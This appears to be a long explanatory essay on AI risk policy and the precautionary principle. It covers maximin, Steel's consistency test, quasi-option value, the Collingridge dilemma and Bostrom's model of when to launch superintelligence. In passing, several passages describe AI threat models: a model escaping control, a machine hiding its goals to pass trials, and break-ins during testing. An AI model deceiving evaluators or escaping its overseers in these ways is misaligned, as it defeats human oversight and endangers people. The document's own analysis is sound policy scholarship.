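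The two sides also disagree about when to act. In a 2025 guide to their view in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so policy should concentrate on deployment. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* forecasters at AI Futures Project, rejects giving speculative risks a lower priority or waiting to act until they are immediate. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, which counts against focusing policy strictly on deployment.

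Some people want the term "AI safety" to cover everything from biased hiring to extinction. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* defends a broader mandate by comparing AI with aviation, where simple inspections grew into strict standards as people learned from decades of failures. That method can't work for extinction, because no one would be left to learn from it. In 2024 the investor Mike Solana complained in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that merging the subjects was a deliberate confusion that benefited people preoccupied with diversity.

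Narayanan and Kapoor object for a different reason. They think that combining their view of AI as normal technology with the expectation of superintelligence risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". Someone who expects superintelligence within five years has reason to halt development, while someone who does not may want AI to spread so that defenders learn to use it. They still welcome shared policies. But their argument about defences against biological weapons is a reason not to label old problems as AI safety, because the label directs attention to the model, and the defences are needed whether or not AI helped to design the virus. A health ministry that funded its vaccine stockpile as AI safety could also lose the money if politicians decided that the danger from AI was overblown.

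## What does the precautionary principle say, and is it coherent?

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that spread through international agreements from the 1980s onwards, some of which demand far more than others. Governments that want to halt a technology because it might be dangerous usually appeal to the principle, as do people who want AI companies to hold back until they can show that their systems are acceptably safe. Both need a reason that holds even when nobody knows the odds of harm. Critics reply that the principle is either too weak to support these demands or too strong to make sense.

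### Rio and Wingspread

The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), adopted at the Earth Summit. Under it, states facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent that damage.

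In January 1998, 32 people met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger version of the principle. They included scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators, a trade unionist and a farmer. Their statement, reproduced in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), covers human health as well as the environment. It calls for precautionary measures when an activity raises threats of harm, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It also places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent rather than the public.

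The participants complained that, under the usual methods of assessing risk, new products got the benefit of the doubt and victims had to prove what had harmed them. Asbestos is a standard example. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators disregarded the danger while its link with lung disease was unproven, and by the time scientists established the link, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

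Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that the philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in every version of the principle. The harm condition describes the damage people fear, the knowledge condition describes how much they need to know about what would cause it, and the remedy is what they should do if both conditions hold. The demand in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence has the same structure.

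| | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Full scientific certainty is lacking | Do not postpone cost-effective measures for that reason |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | Some causal links remain unproved | Take precautionary measures |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Harm from superintelligence | No broad scientific consensus that it will be safe | Prohibit its development |

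A small change to one part can turn a mild precautionary rule into a drastic one. A rule that bans any activity that could possibly cause irreversible harm is much more restrictive than one that requires some scientific evidence of the harm and asks people only to switch to an alternative where they can.

The principle's name often covers three claims, which are easiest to tell apart in a single case. Suppose a laboratory has trained a model that might help amateurs make a pathogen, and nobody has good evidence either way. Under the weak form, uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, so the laboratory cannot defend releasing the model on the grounds that the danger is unproven. Turner and Hartzell note that this demands little, because a company that takes no precautions still complies with the Rio Declaration if it gives another reason, such as expense.

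According to the strong form, uncertainty about a serious danger requires action, so the laboratory must take some precaution. If the burden of proof is shifted, the laboratory may not release the model until it has shown that the model is safe enough, so it cannot release the model if nobody produces any evidence. A person can accept the shifted burden without accepting the strong form. Medicines regulators, for example, make companies test a drug before they sell it, and then approve many drugs that they know will harm some patients.

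Even under the strong form, it is unclear what the laboratory should do, because "precautionary measures" can mean several things. Turner and Hartzell distinguish abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, limiting the damage, and arranging in advance to repair it. For the laboratory, these could mean deleting the model, removing its knowledge of virology, releasing it only to vetted hospitals, or setting up a compensation fund. These measures differ greatly in cost, and two people who endorse the Wingspread statement could disagree about all four.

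### Jonas and the worse forecast

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave an early version of the principle in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He saw that uncertainty about the distant effects of technology could paralyse concern for future people, since someone can answer every gloomy forecast with a cheerful one. He therefore proposed the rule that people should pay "greater heed" to "the prophecy of doom" than to "the prophecy of bliss". He called the attitude behind this rule a heuristic of fear.

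Jonas's rule is attractive when the predicted harm would be irreversible and the predicted benefit could wait. But Turner and Hartzell point out that Jonas did not specify how much more heed the prophecy of doom should get. The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm, among others, object that people who systematically discount good news will end up with distorted beliefs. One reply is that research and regulation can be kept separate. A toxicologist can report that the evidence on a chemical is mixed, and a regulator can then act on the worse reading without believing it.

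Jonas also wanted an absolute ban on gambling with humanity's existence, however unlikely the loss. Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, argues that such a ban cannot guide anyone, because every option carries some slight risk of the forbidden outcome. A government that halts AI research to avoid extinction may lose the medicine that would have stopped an extinction-level plague. Continuing the research and halting it both come with a prophecy of doom, so Jonas's rule does not help the government choose.

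### The risks of precaution

Manson made this the basis of a general objection. He considered what he called the catastrophe principle, which requires a remedy whenever a catastrophe is possible, and compared it to Pascal's wager. The classic reply to Pascal is that there might be a different god, one who rewards people for following the evidence and punishes those who believe only to protect themselves, so belief carries the same possible penalty as unbelief. In the same way, a precaution could always lead to catastrophe in the long run, so the principle requires people both to take the precaution and to refuse it.

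The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised the same objection about environmental policy. He argued that the strong form, taken literally, forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. A country that closes its nuclear power stations for fear of a meltdown might burn more coal instead, which adds to the risk of catastrophic climate change. A ban on genetically modified crops might protect wild plants but leave people hungry. Sunstein thinks people overlook such conflicts because they focus on one danger at a time.

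Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, describes the result as a dilemma. The weak form is true but trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and the strong form is substantive but incoherent. The asbestos case somewhat weakens the charge of triviality, since a rule that reasonable people accept may still be worth writing down if officials and manufacturers often break it. But the weak form is far from enough for people who want AI companies to stop. Their case depends on whether a stronger version can be coherent.

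### Maximin and a worked example

The simplest way to make the strong form precise is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a country must decide whether to adopt a new technology. The numbers below measure how well its people's lives would go.

| | All goes well | The technology causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 |
| Hold back | 40 | 40 |

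The worst outcome of proceeding is −1,000 and the worst outcome of holding back is 40, so a government that follows maximin holds back. If the government uses expected value, it needs the probability *p* of the disaster. Proceeding is worth

100 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p* = 100 − 1,100*p*

which is more than 40 as long as *p* is below 60/1,100, or about 5.5 per cent. At 1 per cent, proceeding is worth 89, more than twice as much as holding back. Maximin still favours holding back at 1 per cent, and would do so at one in a billion. It would also favour holding back if that left the country at −999.

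Manson and Sunstein raise the further possibility that another disaster, perhaps a plague, is coming and that only the new technology can avert it.

| | All goes well | The technology causes a disaster | Another disaster comes, which only the technology averts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Hold back | 40 | 40 | −1,000 |

The worst outcome is now −1,000 in both rows, so maximin no longer favours either option. Breaking the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes would favour proceeding, by 100 to 40. Maximin is also far too sensitive to small changes in these values. If the plague were valued at −1,001, maximin would require proceeding, and if it were valued at −999, maximin would require holding back, even if one of the disasters were a thousand times more likely than the other.

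In *The Limits of Precaution*, Hansson (1997) accepts maximin as a formal version of the principle and concludes that people must apply precaution symmetrically, looking as carefully for the worst outcome of holding back as for the worst outcome of going ahead.

Some economists prefer a rule called minimax regret. Regret is how far a choice falls short of the best one that could have been made, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the first table, the largest possible regret is 1,040 for proceeding (the gap between 40 and −1,000) and 60 for holding back, so the country should hold back. In the second table, it is still 1,040 for proceeding but 1,100 for holding back, so the country should proceed. Supporters like that the rule counts forgone benefits. Hansson rejects it as a version of precaution because caution means avoiding the worst cases,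 not disappointment. Steel concludes from disputes like this one that a principle meant to guide policy cannot be identical to two rules that contradict each other.

### Gardiner's conditions

One way to rescue maximin is to use it only where it makes sense. Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher known for his work on climate change, proposed this in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), borrowing from John Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions for using the rule:

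- The choosers cannot know how likely the outcomes are, or can guess only very insecurely.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they would reject have unacceptable worst outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is fire insurance. A homeowner pays a premium she will hardly miss to avoid a loss she could not bear. In the first table, the conditions hold if a life at 40 is already decent and the extra 60 adds only luxuries. In the second table they fail, because holding back no longer guarantees an acceptable minimum.

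Both sides of the AI dispute can use this list to say where they differ. Few people think the odds are well known, and both sides regard extinction as unacceptable. But someone with an incurable illness cares a great deal about what AI might achieve above the present minimum. Coxon's former colleagues, who fear a less careful rival, deny that holding back guarantees any minimum.

Steel objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe at almost no cost, nearly every rule recommends it, so the case for taking it is no evidence for maximin in harder circumstances. In Steel's view, Gardiner's principle is coherent but trivial. That seems a little harsh, since governments do sometimes neglect inexpensive precautions, as they did when they failed to prepare for a pandemic before COVID-19. But stopping AI development would not be inexpensive,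 so Gardiner's principle does little to support proposals to do it.

### Steel's test of consistency

Other defenders of the principle tried to block the objection more directly, and Steel explains why several of these attempts fail. Requiring a minimum of evidence does not help if the evidence for the precaution's own dangers also reaches that minimum. Per Sandin suggested judging a precaution only against the danger that people have in mind. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics is being cautious about infection, and the growth of resistant bacteria does not count against the prescription. Steel replies that there is no good reason to ignore a serious side effect just because it belongs to another context. Arguing that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it does not help either, because a government that enacts a regulation is also acting, and the regulation may harm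 people.

Steel's own version has three components. The first is that people should avoid any decision rule under which scientific uncertainty would stall action against a serious threat. The second is the trio of harm, knowledge and remedy, which people adjust to each case. The third is proportionality, the idea that the remedy should match the plausibility and severity of the threat. Steel divides proportionality into two requirements. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means choosing the least costly of the precautions that are consistent in this sense.

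In the second table, a government could not justify holding back with the rule "ban anything that might possibly cause a disaster", because holding back might possibly cause one too. It could use the rule "ban anything that scientists have some evidence will cause a disaster" if there was evidence that the technology would cause one and no evidence that a plague was coming. Steel applies the test to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The principle cannot justify a pre-emptive war if no version of it can consistently recommend one.

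The test has some force against the demands people make about AI. If one company stops work because its next model might escape control, a less careful company might take its place and lose control of a worse model. The mere possibility of losing control therefore cannot justify one company's stopping alone. An international agreement with inspections answers that objection, but its supporters must still show that the agreement would not create an equally plausible danger, such as a secret military programme.

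A person who dislikes a technology can set the knowledge condition low enough to include its dangers but high enough to exclude the dangers of banning it. Steel's first component rules out an impossibly high condition but still allows many lower ones. The protection against this abuse is the requirement to state the condition openly and apply it to both sets of dangers.

### Ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, the statistician and essayist Nassim Taleb, with Read and colleagues (2014), reserves precaution for risks of *ruin*, meaning irreversible damage that spreads through a whole system. A gambler who loses all his money, for example, cannot keep playing to win it back. They keep ordinary cost-benefit analysis for damage that stays local and leaves people able to recover. Where ruin is possible, they want whoever proposes the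 action to show that it is almost certainly safe.

They argue that small risks of ruin add up. If an action carries a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin and people repeat it 10,000 times, the chance that ruin strikes at some point is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

and after 50,000 repetitions it exceeds 99 per cent. Each action may look reasonable on its own, and the policy of allowing them is still fatal. Their judgement of particular technologies may surprise people who associate precaution with green politics. They would restrict genetically modified crops severely, because genes can spread across the planet, but they treat nuclear power as a matter for ordinary risk management, because an accident does limited damage that engineers understand better.

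This calculation assumes that the risk stays the same each time. If people learned enough from each action to halve the risk of the next, the total chance of ruin would never exceed two in 10,000, however often they acted. So the case against repeatedly taking small risks with AI depends on whether each new system is safer than the one before, and a company building increasingly powerful models cannot assume that it will be.

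Taleb and colleagues' other argument is weaker. They treat the harm of ruin as infinite because it lasts for ever, which repeats the reasoning of Pascal's wager. But if holding back also carries some chance of ruin, both options have infinite expected harm, whether the chance is 50 per cent or one in a billion. They reply in effect that natural risks are practically zero, because life has survived three billion years in which nature made trillions of small variations a day. This is a fair reason to trust wild plants over engineered ones. It is much less reassuring about a world without advanced AI, because that world would still contain nuclear weapons and laboratories able to engineer viruses, which have no such long record of safety.

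Their principle would clearly cover a superintelligence that escaped control, but it doesn't cover biased hiring software, however unjust that software is. Kasirzadeh's slow collapse is harder to classify, because each disruption is local and recoverable and only the combination is ruinous.

### Which disasters are realistic?

All these repairs require people to distinguish a realistic disaster from a fantasy. Henry Shue, who writes on the ethics of climate change, calls this an anti-paranoia requirement. Without it, a government would have to act on the theory that 5G telephone masts make people ill. Turner and Hartzell point out the opposite danger, that the more evidence people demand before they count something as a threat, the less useful the principle is in the uncertain cases it was meant for.

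Chlorofluorocarbons show how much the standard of evidence matters. No sensible standard would have stopped their sale in the 1930s. A government that required only a plausible mechanism of harm would have acted in 1974, when chemists described one, while a government that waited for visible damage would have acted in 1985, when British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

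Under David Resnik's version of the precautionary principle, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a threat has to be plausible. People can judge this without assigning the threat a probability, by considering whether it fits what scientists already know, whether similar things have happened before, and how much it would explain. But they will still disagree about how plausible a threat must be for the principle to apply.

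Another problem is how to treat doubtful evidence. Suppose a climate model gives an 18 per cent chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet will start to collapse by 2050, and experts think there is an even chance that the model is sound. Multiplying the two gives 9 per cent. The less reliable the model, the lower the result, so weaker evidence seems to justify less caution. That looks backwards, because an unreliable model may also underestimate the danger.

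Whether doubt about a forecast calls for more or less caution depends on which outcome is under discussion. Doubt widens the range of what might happen. If scientists expect the North Sea to rise by at most one metre this century but doubt their methods, they should perhaps plan for two. Once they have fixed the worst outcome that the evidence supports at all, however, further doubt about that evidence makes the outcome less credible, and they should be less cautious about it. Similarly, doubt about a forecast of moderate job losses from AI should make people worry more about a severe slump, but doubt about the steps that lead from a clever machine to human extinction should make them worry less about extinction, because the range of outcomes can hardly extend to anything worse.

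By these standards, an engineered pandemic is a realistic threat. Pandemics have happened, biologists understand how pathogens spread, and several separate lines of evidence agree. The takeover that Häggström describes has a rough mechanism and some small precedents in the break-ins of 2026, but its final steps are vague and experts' estimates of its likelihood differ by orders of magnitude. It counts as a realistic threat only if the bar is low, and the principle itself cannot settle how high the bar should be.

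### Does precaution have a core?

Gardiner and Steel both look for one idea that unites the versions. Mariam Thalos, in *There is no core to precaution* (2009), denies that there is one. She takes navigation as her model and argues that precaution consists of many separate practices, each suited to a different stage between noticing a dilemma and resolving it. In fog, a captain may slow the ship, post a lookout and sound the horn. If a rock suddenly appears, the captain may need to turn sharply instead of slowing down. Thalos thinks it is as odd to rank precautionary principles from weak to strong as it would be to rank these responses that way.

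Steel objects to the view that there are many precautionary principles, one for each kind of circumstance. Either something makes them all precautionary, and so unifies them, or nothing does, and the treaties that call on states to follow the principle call for nothing in particular. Thalos still seems right about practice. A company that tests a model during training, releases it in stages and keeps a plan for withdrawing it takes three precautions that no single formula would have produced. But a captain's practices for sailing in fog work because sailors have centuries of experience with it, and nobody has comparable experience with superintelligence.

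### Peterson's theorem

Manson and Sunstein argue that the strong form contradicts itself. Martin Peterson, a philosopher who works on decision theory, tried in 2006 to prove something different, that the principle contradicts other things rational people believe. He did not need to choose among the versions, because he started from a claim so modest that he thought every defender must accept it:

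- *Precaution*: if one option is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, people should prefer the safer one, provided that the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.

"Fatal" here means worse than some line that people draw, and "sufficiently" is deliberately vague. He added three conditions on rational choice:

- *Ordering*: people can rank all the options, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
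- *Dominance*: people do not prefer one option to another that turns out at least as well whatever happens.
- *Trade-off*: some real increase in the chance of a fatal outcome can be exactly offset by a better chance of a good outcome instead of a mediocre one.

Peterson proved that no set of preferences can satisfy all four conditions. He concluded that people should give up precaution as a rule for choosing actions, though it might still guide what they believe.

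An example shows the source of the trouble. Suppose "sufficiently more likely" means at least five percentage points more likely. Policy 0 carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Policy 1 carries 2 per cent, but its chance of prosperity is enough higher that people find it at least as good. Policy 2 carries 3 per cent, with another improvement, and so on up to Policy 5, with 6 per cent. No single step is large enough to trigger *precaution*, and people find each policy at least as good as the one before. By *ordering*, Policy 5 must then be at least as good as Policy 0. But its chance of catastrophe is five points higher, so by *precaution* people must prefer Policy 0. The dying woman who traded her guaranteed year of life for ever longer odds had a similar problem.

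Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, replies that Peterson misdescribes the principle, because his formal version compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. Boyer-Kassem imagines two ways of repairing a leaking nuclear plant. With illustrative numbers, repair Y kills the team in one situation, which has a probability of 20 per cent, and repair X kills them in any of five situations, each with a probability of 10 per cent. Peterson's version compares 20 per cent with 10 and favours X. But X has a 50 per cent chance of killing the team, so anybody who cares about precaution would choose Y.

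He also objects that Peterson's theorem assumes people can list the possible outcomes, when the principle matters most in cases where they cannot, as with chlorofluorocarbons. He adds that *Trade-off* assumes what it is meant to prove, because calling an outcome fatal means that ordinary benefits cannot make up for it.

Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, finds the nuclear example easy to answer. If situations that lead to the same result count as one, as they should, X carries a 50 per cent chance of death and the verdict is correct. He admits that an option with several different fatal outcomes can still defeat Peterson's version, and so restricts it to cases with only one fatal outcome. A general principle that gives the wrong answer in simple cases is still false. He also shows that *trade-off* does not require exact offsetting, only that some increase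 in the chance of a fatal outcome can be at least made up for. He argues that people already act as if they believed this about AI, since they support research that may raise the chance of catastrophe because they expect it to reduce road deaths and make diagnoses more accurate.

A defender might prefer to ignore catastrophic risks below some fixed level. Stefánsson proves that this version has a different problem, because officials can no longer judge policies one at a time. If they ignore any risk below 1 per cent and approve ten products that each carry a 0.5 per cent risk, they accept a combined risk of nearly 5 per cent without considering it.

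Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends the result to two cases where defenders of the principle had claimed it does not apply. Under deep uncertainty, people may be unable to say which of two events is more likely. Under incommensurability, they may be unable to say either that one of two outcomes is better or that the two are equal. Stewart shows that the conflict remains in both cases, and he needs fewer assumptions than Peterson did. He drops *ordering* and *dominance*, and replaces *trade-off* with the claim that in at least one pair of options, the much riskier one is still acceptable.

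A patient choosing between two operations faces such a pair. Each could restore her sight, leave her blind or kill her. The first kills 1 per cent of patients and restores the sight of 10 per cent, while the second kills 3 per cent and restores the sight of 90 per cent. If death counts as fatal and 3 per cent as sufficiently more than 1, *precaution* rules out the second operation. Anyone who thinks she may reasonably choose it must then reject the principle as Peterson and Stewart formulate it.

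Put like this, the theorem is less surprising than Peterson's title, *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, suggests. A veto on the riskier option is incompatible with ever allowing it. Boyer-Kassem made much the same observation and took it as a defence of the principle, since nobody who really believes in the veto will accept the trade. But a government that always applied the veto would have to refuse any more than negligible increase in catastrophic risk, whatever the benefit, and Stefánsson notes that most defenders of the principle consider that absolutist reading unfair to them.

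### Caution by degrees

Peterson, Stefánsson and Stewart all criticize precaution as a rule for choosing between options. Their criticisms don't apply to the weak form of the principle, which only rules out using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, or to the burden-of-proof form, which determines who must produce evidence. They also allow for rules that give caution weight without making it decisive.

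Stewart describes one such rule, which applies trade-offs first and precaution second. It suits people who can agree on a range of probabilities but not on a single figure. Suppose experts think the chance of disaster in the first table lies somewhere between 0.001 and 10 per cent. The expected value of proceeding is almost 100 at the low end and −10 at the high end, while that of holding back is 40 throughout. Each option is therefore the best at some probability in the range, so both pass the first stage. At the second stage, the government compares the lowest expected value of each option, −10 for proceeding and 40 for holding back, and holds back.

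If the range stopped at 2 per cent, proceeding would be worth at least 78. It would beat holding back at every probability in the range, so caution would not affect the choice. Under this rule, unlike maximin, a remote possibility does not outweigh everything else.

It also handles the rival disaster, which maximin could not. If the chance of the plague might be as high as 10 per cent, the lowest expected value of holding back falls to −64, and the country should proceed. If that chance cannot exceed 4 per cent, the lowest expected value is about −2, and the country should hold back. The decision then depends on how likely each disaster could be, given the evidence, which Manson and Sunstein complained that the principle ignored. Some defenders of precaution, including Steel in recent work, would reverse the order, avoiding catastrophe first and then comparing benefits. That protects people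 better from the technology, but it gives avoiding even a tiny risk of catastrophe priority over any benefit.

Lara Buchak, another philosopher, builds caution into the weighing itself. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, lets worse outcomes count for more than they do in ordinary expected value, to a degree that depends on the chooser's attitude to risk. In one of her illustrations, a cautious person squares the probability of doing better than the worst case. Proceeding in the first table is then worth

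−1,000 + 1,100 × (1 − *p*)²

At a 5 per cent chance of disaster, this comes to about −7, so she holds back, although the ordinary expected value is 45. At 2 per cent it comes to about 56, so she proceeds. The chance of disaster at which she changes her mind falls from about 5.5 per cent to 2.8 per cent.

On this view, a benefit can still outweigh a danger, but it has to be larger than it otherwise would. Buchak argues that policies affecting future people should be very cautious in this way, because nobody knows how much risk those people would accept. Deciding for them also raises a question of consent. Her later *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this aversion to bad outcomes supports precaution better than a dislike of unknown odds does. If she is right, people can have reason to be careful even when they know the probabilities.

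Munthe describes the task as finding an acceptable price of precaution. Carelessness and precaution both have moral drawbacks, and a sound principle has to balance them. He adds that people can nearly always postpone a decision to learn more, an option the tables leave out.

Caution by degrees also gives the burden of proof a definite size. In the example, builders who want to proceed would have to show that the chance of disaster is below 2.8 per cent instead of 5.5. By the rule of three, that would take about 108 harmless releases of comparable systems instead of 55. If the loss from disaster were a million instead of a thousand, the limit would drop to about three in 100,000 and the number of releases would rise to 100,000. No laboratory will ever have such a record, so builders would have to argue from how the system works.

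## What does caution cost, and when is waiting worth it?

Most people who appeal to precaution over AI mainly want time. Someone who cannot tell whether a technology is safe can often put off the decision and learn more, as Munthe noted. Economists have shown that waiting can be the best choice even for people with no special fear of bad outcomes. But if advanced AI could cure diseases, some people it would have saved will die during the wait.

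### Waiting to find out

The economic argument began with the development of wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much the untouched land will be worth. Developed land cannot be restored, so there is value in keeping the choice open until better information is available. They called this the *quasi-option value*. The economist Claude Henry independently reached the same conclusion that year.

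Suppose a government can release a technology that it could never withdraw. The technology is equally likely to be worth 100 or −80, so its expected value is

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−80) = 10

which is better than nothing, and a government that looks only at expected value would release it today. Now suppose that a year of tests would show which case is the real one, and that the delay costs 10. The government would then go ahead only in the good case:

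0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 10 = 40

Waiting is worth 40, four times as much as the best the government could do by deciding today, which is 10. The formula in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, subtracts the second figure from the first, giving a quasi-option value of 30. This calculation doesn't assume a dislike of risk.

If the government learns nothing from the year of tests, it faces the same gamble as before and has lost 10. Real tests usually fall between these extremes. If they are right 80 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 22. Waiting is better than immediate release only if the tests are right more than two-thirds of the time, and no test justifies a delay that loses 40 or more.

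Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, observes that cost-benefit analysts usually replace uncertain future benefits with their average and then decide at once. He shows that information can never have a negative value, because a decision-maker can ignore it if it turns out to be useless. The same mathematics applies to a share option, which lets its holder see where the share price goes before deciding whether to buy at a fixed price.

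This reasoning also counts against a permanent ban. In the OECD chapter's example, keeping a forest for ever is worth 320 if its plants contain valuable genetic information and 60 if they do not. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140. If the plants are equally likely to be valuable or not, promising never to clear the forest is worth 190 on average. Waiting to find out, and clearing it only if they are not valuable, is worth 230. Someone who opposes superintelligence for this reason should want a ban with conditions for lifting it, like the one in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence.

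The chapter uses climate policy to show that both acting and waiting can close off options. Money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait for better science, but carbon dioxide builds up during the wait and the warming may be irreversible too. The same is true of AI, since delaying it could also cause irreversible losses, such as the death of a patient next year for lack of a cure.

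### Learning while there is still a choice

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. That is reasonable for a forest, which botanists can study while it stands, but less so for AI, because people learn much of what they want to know about it only by using it. A school that keeps chatbots out for five years will not learn how its own pupils would have fared with them. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies the point to companies deciding whether to adopt AI. A company that waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about how AI would fit its own work. A limited pilot costs something, but it lets the company find out without fully committing.

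The British scholar David Collingridge described the wider problem in a 1980 book on the social control of technology. Early in a technology's life, people can easily change its course, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they can see the harms, "control has become costly and slow", as quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that a young technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only as people deploy it widely and build it into social and economic life. A town council in 1910 could have kept cars out of the centre with a single by-law but did not know that it might want to, and by 1970 the town's residents lived in suburbs that they could not leave without a car.

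The Collingridge dilemma weakens the argument for waiting, because delay is worthwhile only if people learn what they need to know while they still have a choice. With many technologies, they learn it through widespread use, when it is too late to choose.

Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain that scholars often cite the dilemma and neglect the remedies. These include keeping several technical options available, choosing designs that tolerate mistakes, and preferring many small units to a few huge ones. For example, a hospital that buys scan-reading software from three suppliers, and keeps enough radiologists to manage without any of it, can drop a program that turns out to miss tumours. Collingridge also thought that experience with similar technologies could help people avoid big mistakes before they know much about a new one.

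Running small trials and keeping alternatives available work well for chatbots in schools or software that sorts job applications, but poorly for a superintelligence. If a machine can escape and overpower its makers, a small trial may be as dangerous as a full release, and a machine that hides its goals will do well in the trial. How much people can learn safely then depends on how much they can infer about stronger systems from weaker ones.

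Waiting also keeps an option open only if nobody else goes ahead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that if a disaster would strike every developer no matter who caused it, the risk cancels out of each developer's decision about when to launch, so a greater danger does not slow the race.

### The patient and the surgeon

The worked example used an invented figure of 10 for the cost of waiting. Bostrom (2026) tries to estimate the real cost in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and his conclusion surprised people who knew him as a leading voice on extinction. He writes that developing superintelligence "is not like playing Russian roulette", because a person who declines to play goes home safe. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, she has a small but growing chance of dying each day. With one, she may die on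 the table, but if she survives she can expect many more years in better health. Whether she should have it now depends on the odds, how bad her present life is, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to turn up soon.

The disease in this comparison is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and everyone now alive will eventually die. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with the right aims could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He asks what risk of death people should accept for those benefits, counting only the interests of people who already exist.

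His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence today with never launching one. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, since life expectancy worldwide is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he supposes, everyone would face the yearly risk of death of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. A person who kept that risk for life would live on average 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy as long as

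(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below 97 per cent.

The answer depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If medicine improved but ageing remained, and success raised remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life now, it would be 67 per cent. Both limits are far above any risk that a regulator would accept from a medicine for healthy people. But comparing superintelligence with never building it does little to address the case for delay, because most people who want a delay would accept superintelligence if someone could make it safe.

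### How long to wait

Bostrom therefore turns to timing. He supposes that safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed fraction every year. Meanwhile people die at a steady 2.5 per cent a year, which is what a remaining life expectancy of 40 years implies if the risk is the same at every age. His formula for the best moment to launch gives these waits:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
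|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

If a risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, it will be about 19 per cent after eight months. Waiting another year would lower it by nearly 2 more percentage points, but 2.5 per cent of people would die in that year, and a successful launch would have saved most of them. Waiting beyond eight months would therefore lose more lives than it saved.

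The best wait is short when safety progress is rapid, because the danger is soon gone, and also when progress is very slow, because many people would die during a longer wait for a negligible gain in safety. In between, when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily, the best wait can exceed ten years. If the risk never falls, launching at once is best under the same formula, even when the chance of killing everyone is 95 per cent.

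These figures also depend on how people value life after the launch. Some people care less about a year of life because it is far off, which economists call pure time preference. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the centuries after a successful launch are worth less, while the loss from an early death stays nearly the same. The best wait in the 20 per cent case then lengthens from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, it is best to launch immediately, because each year of delay keeps people from the better life. But at that discount rate and that pace of safety work, an immediate launch is best only if the risk is below about 34 per cent, however good life afterwards would be.

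Most people would also refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom accounts for this by giving extra years less value as a life gets longer, at a rate taken from health economics. This lengthens the waits somewhat but doesn't change the overall result.

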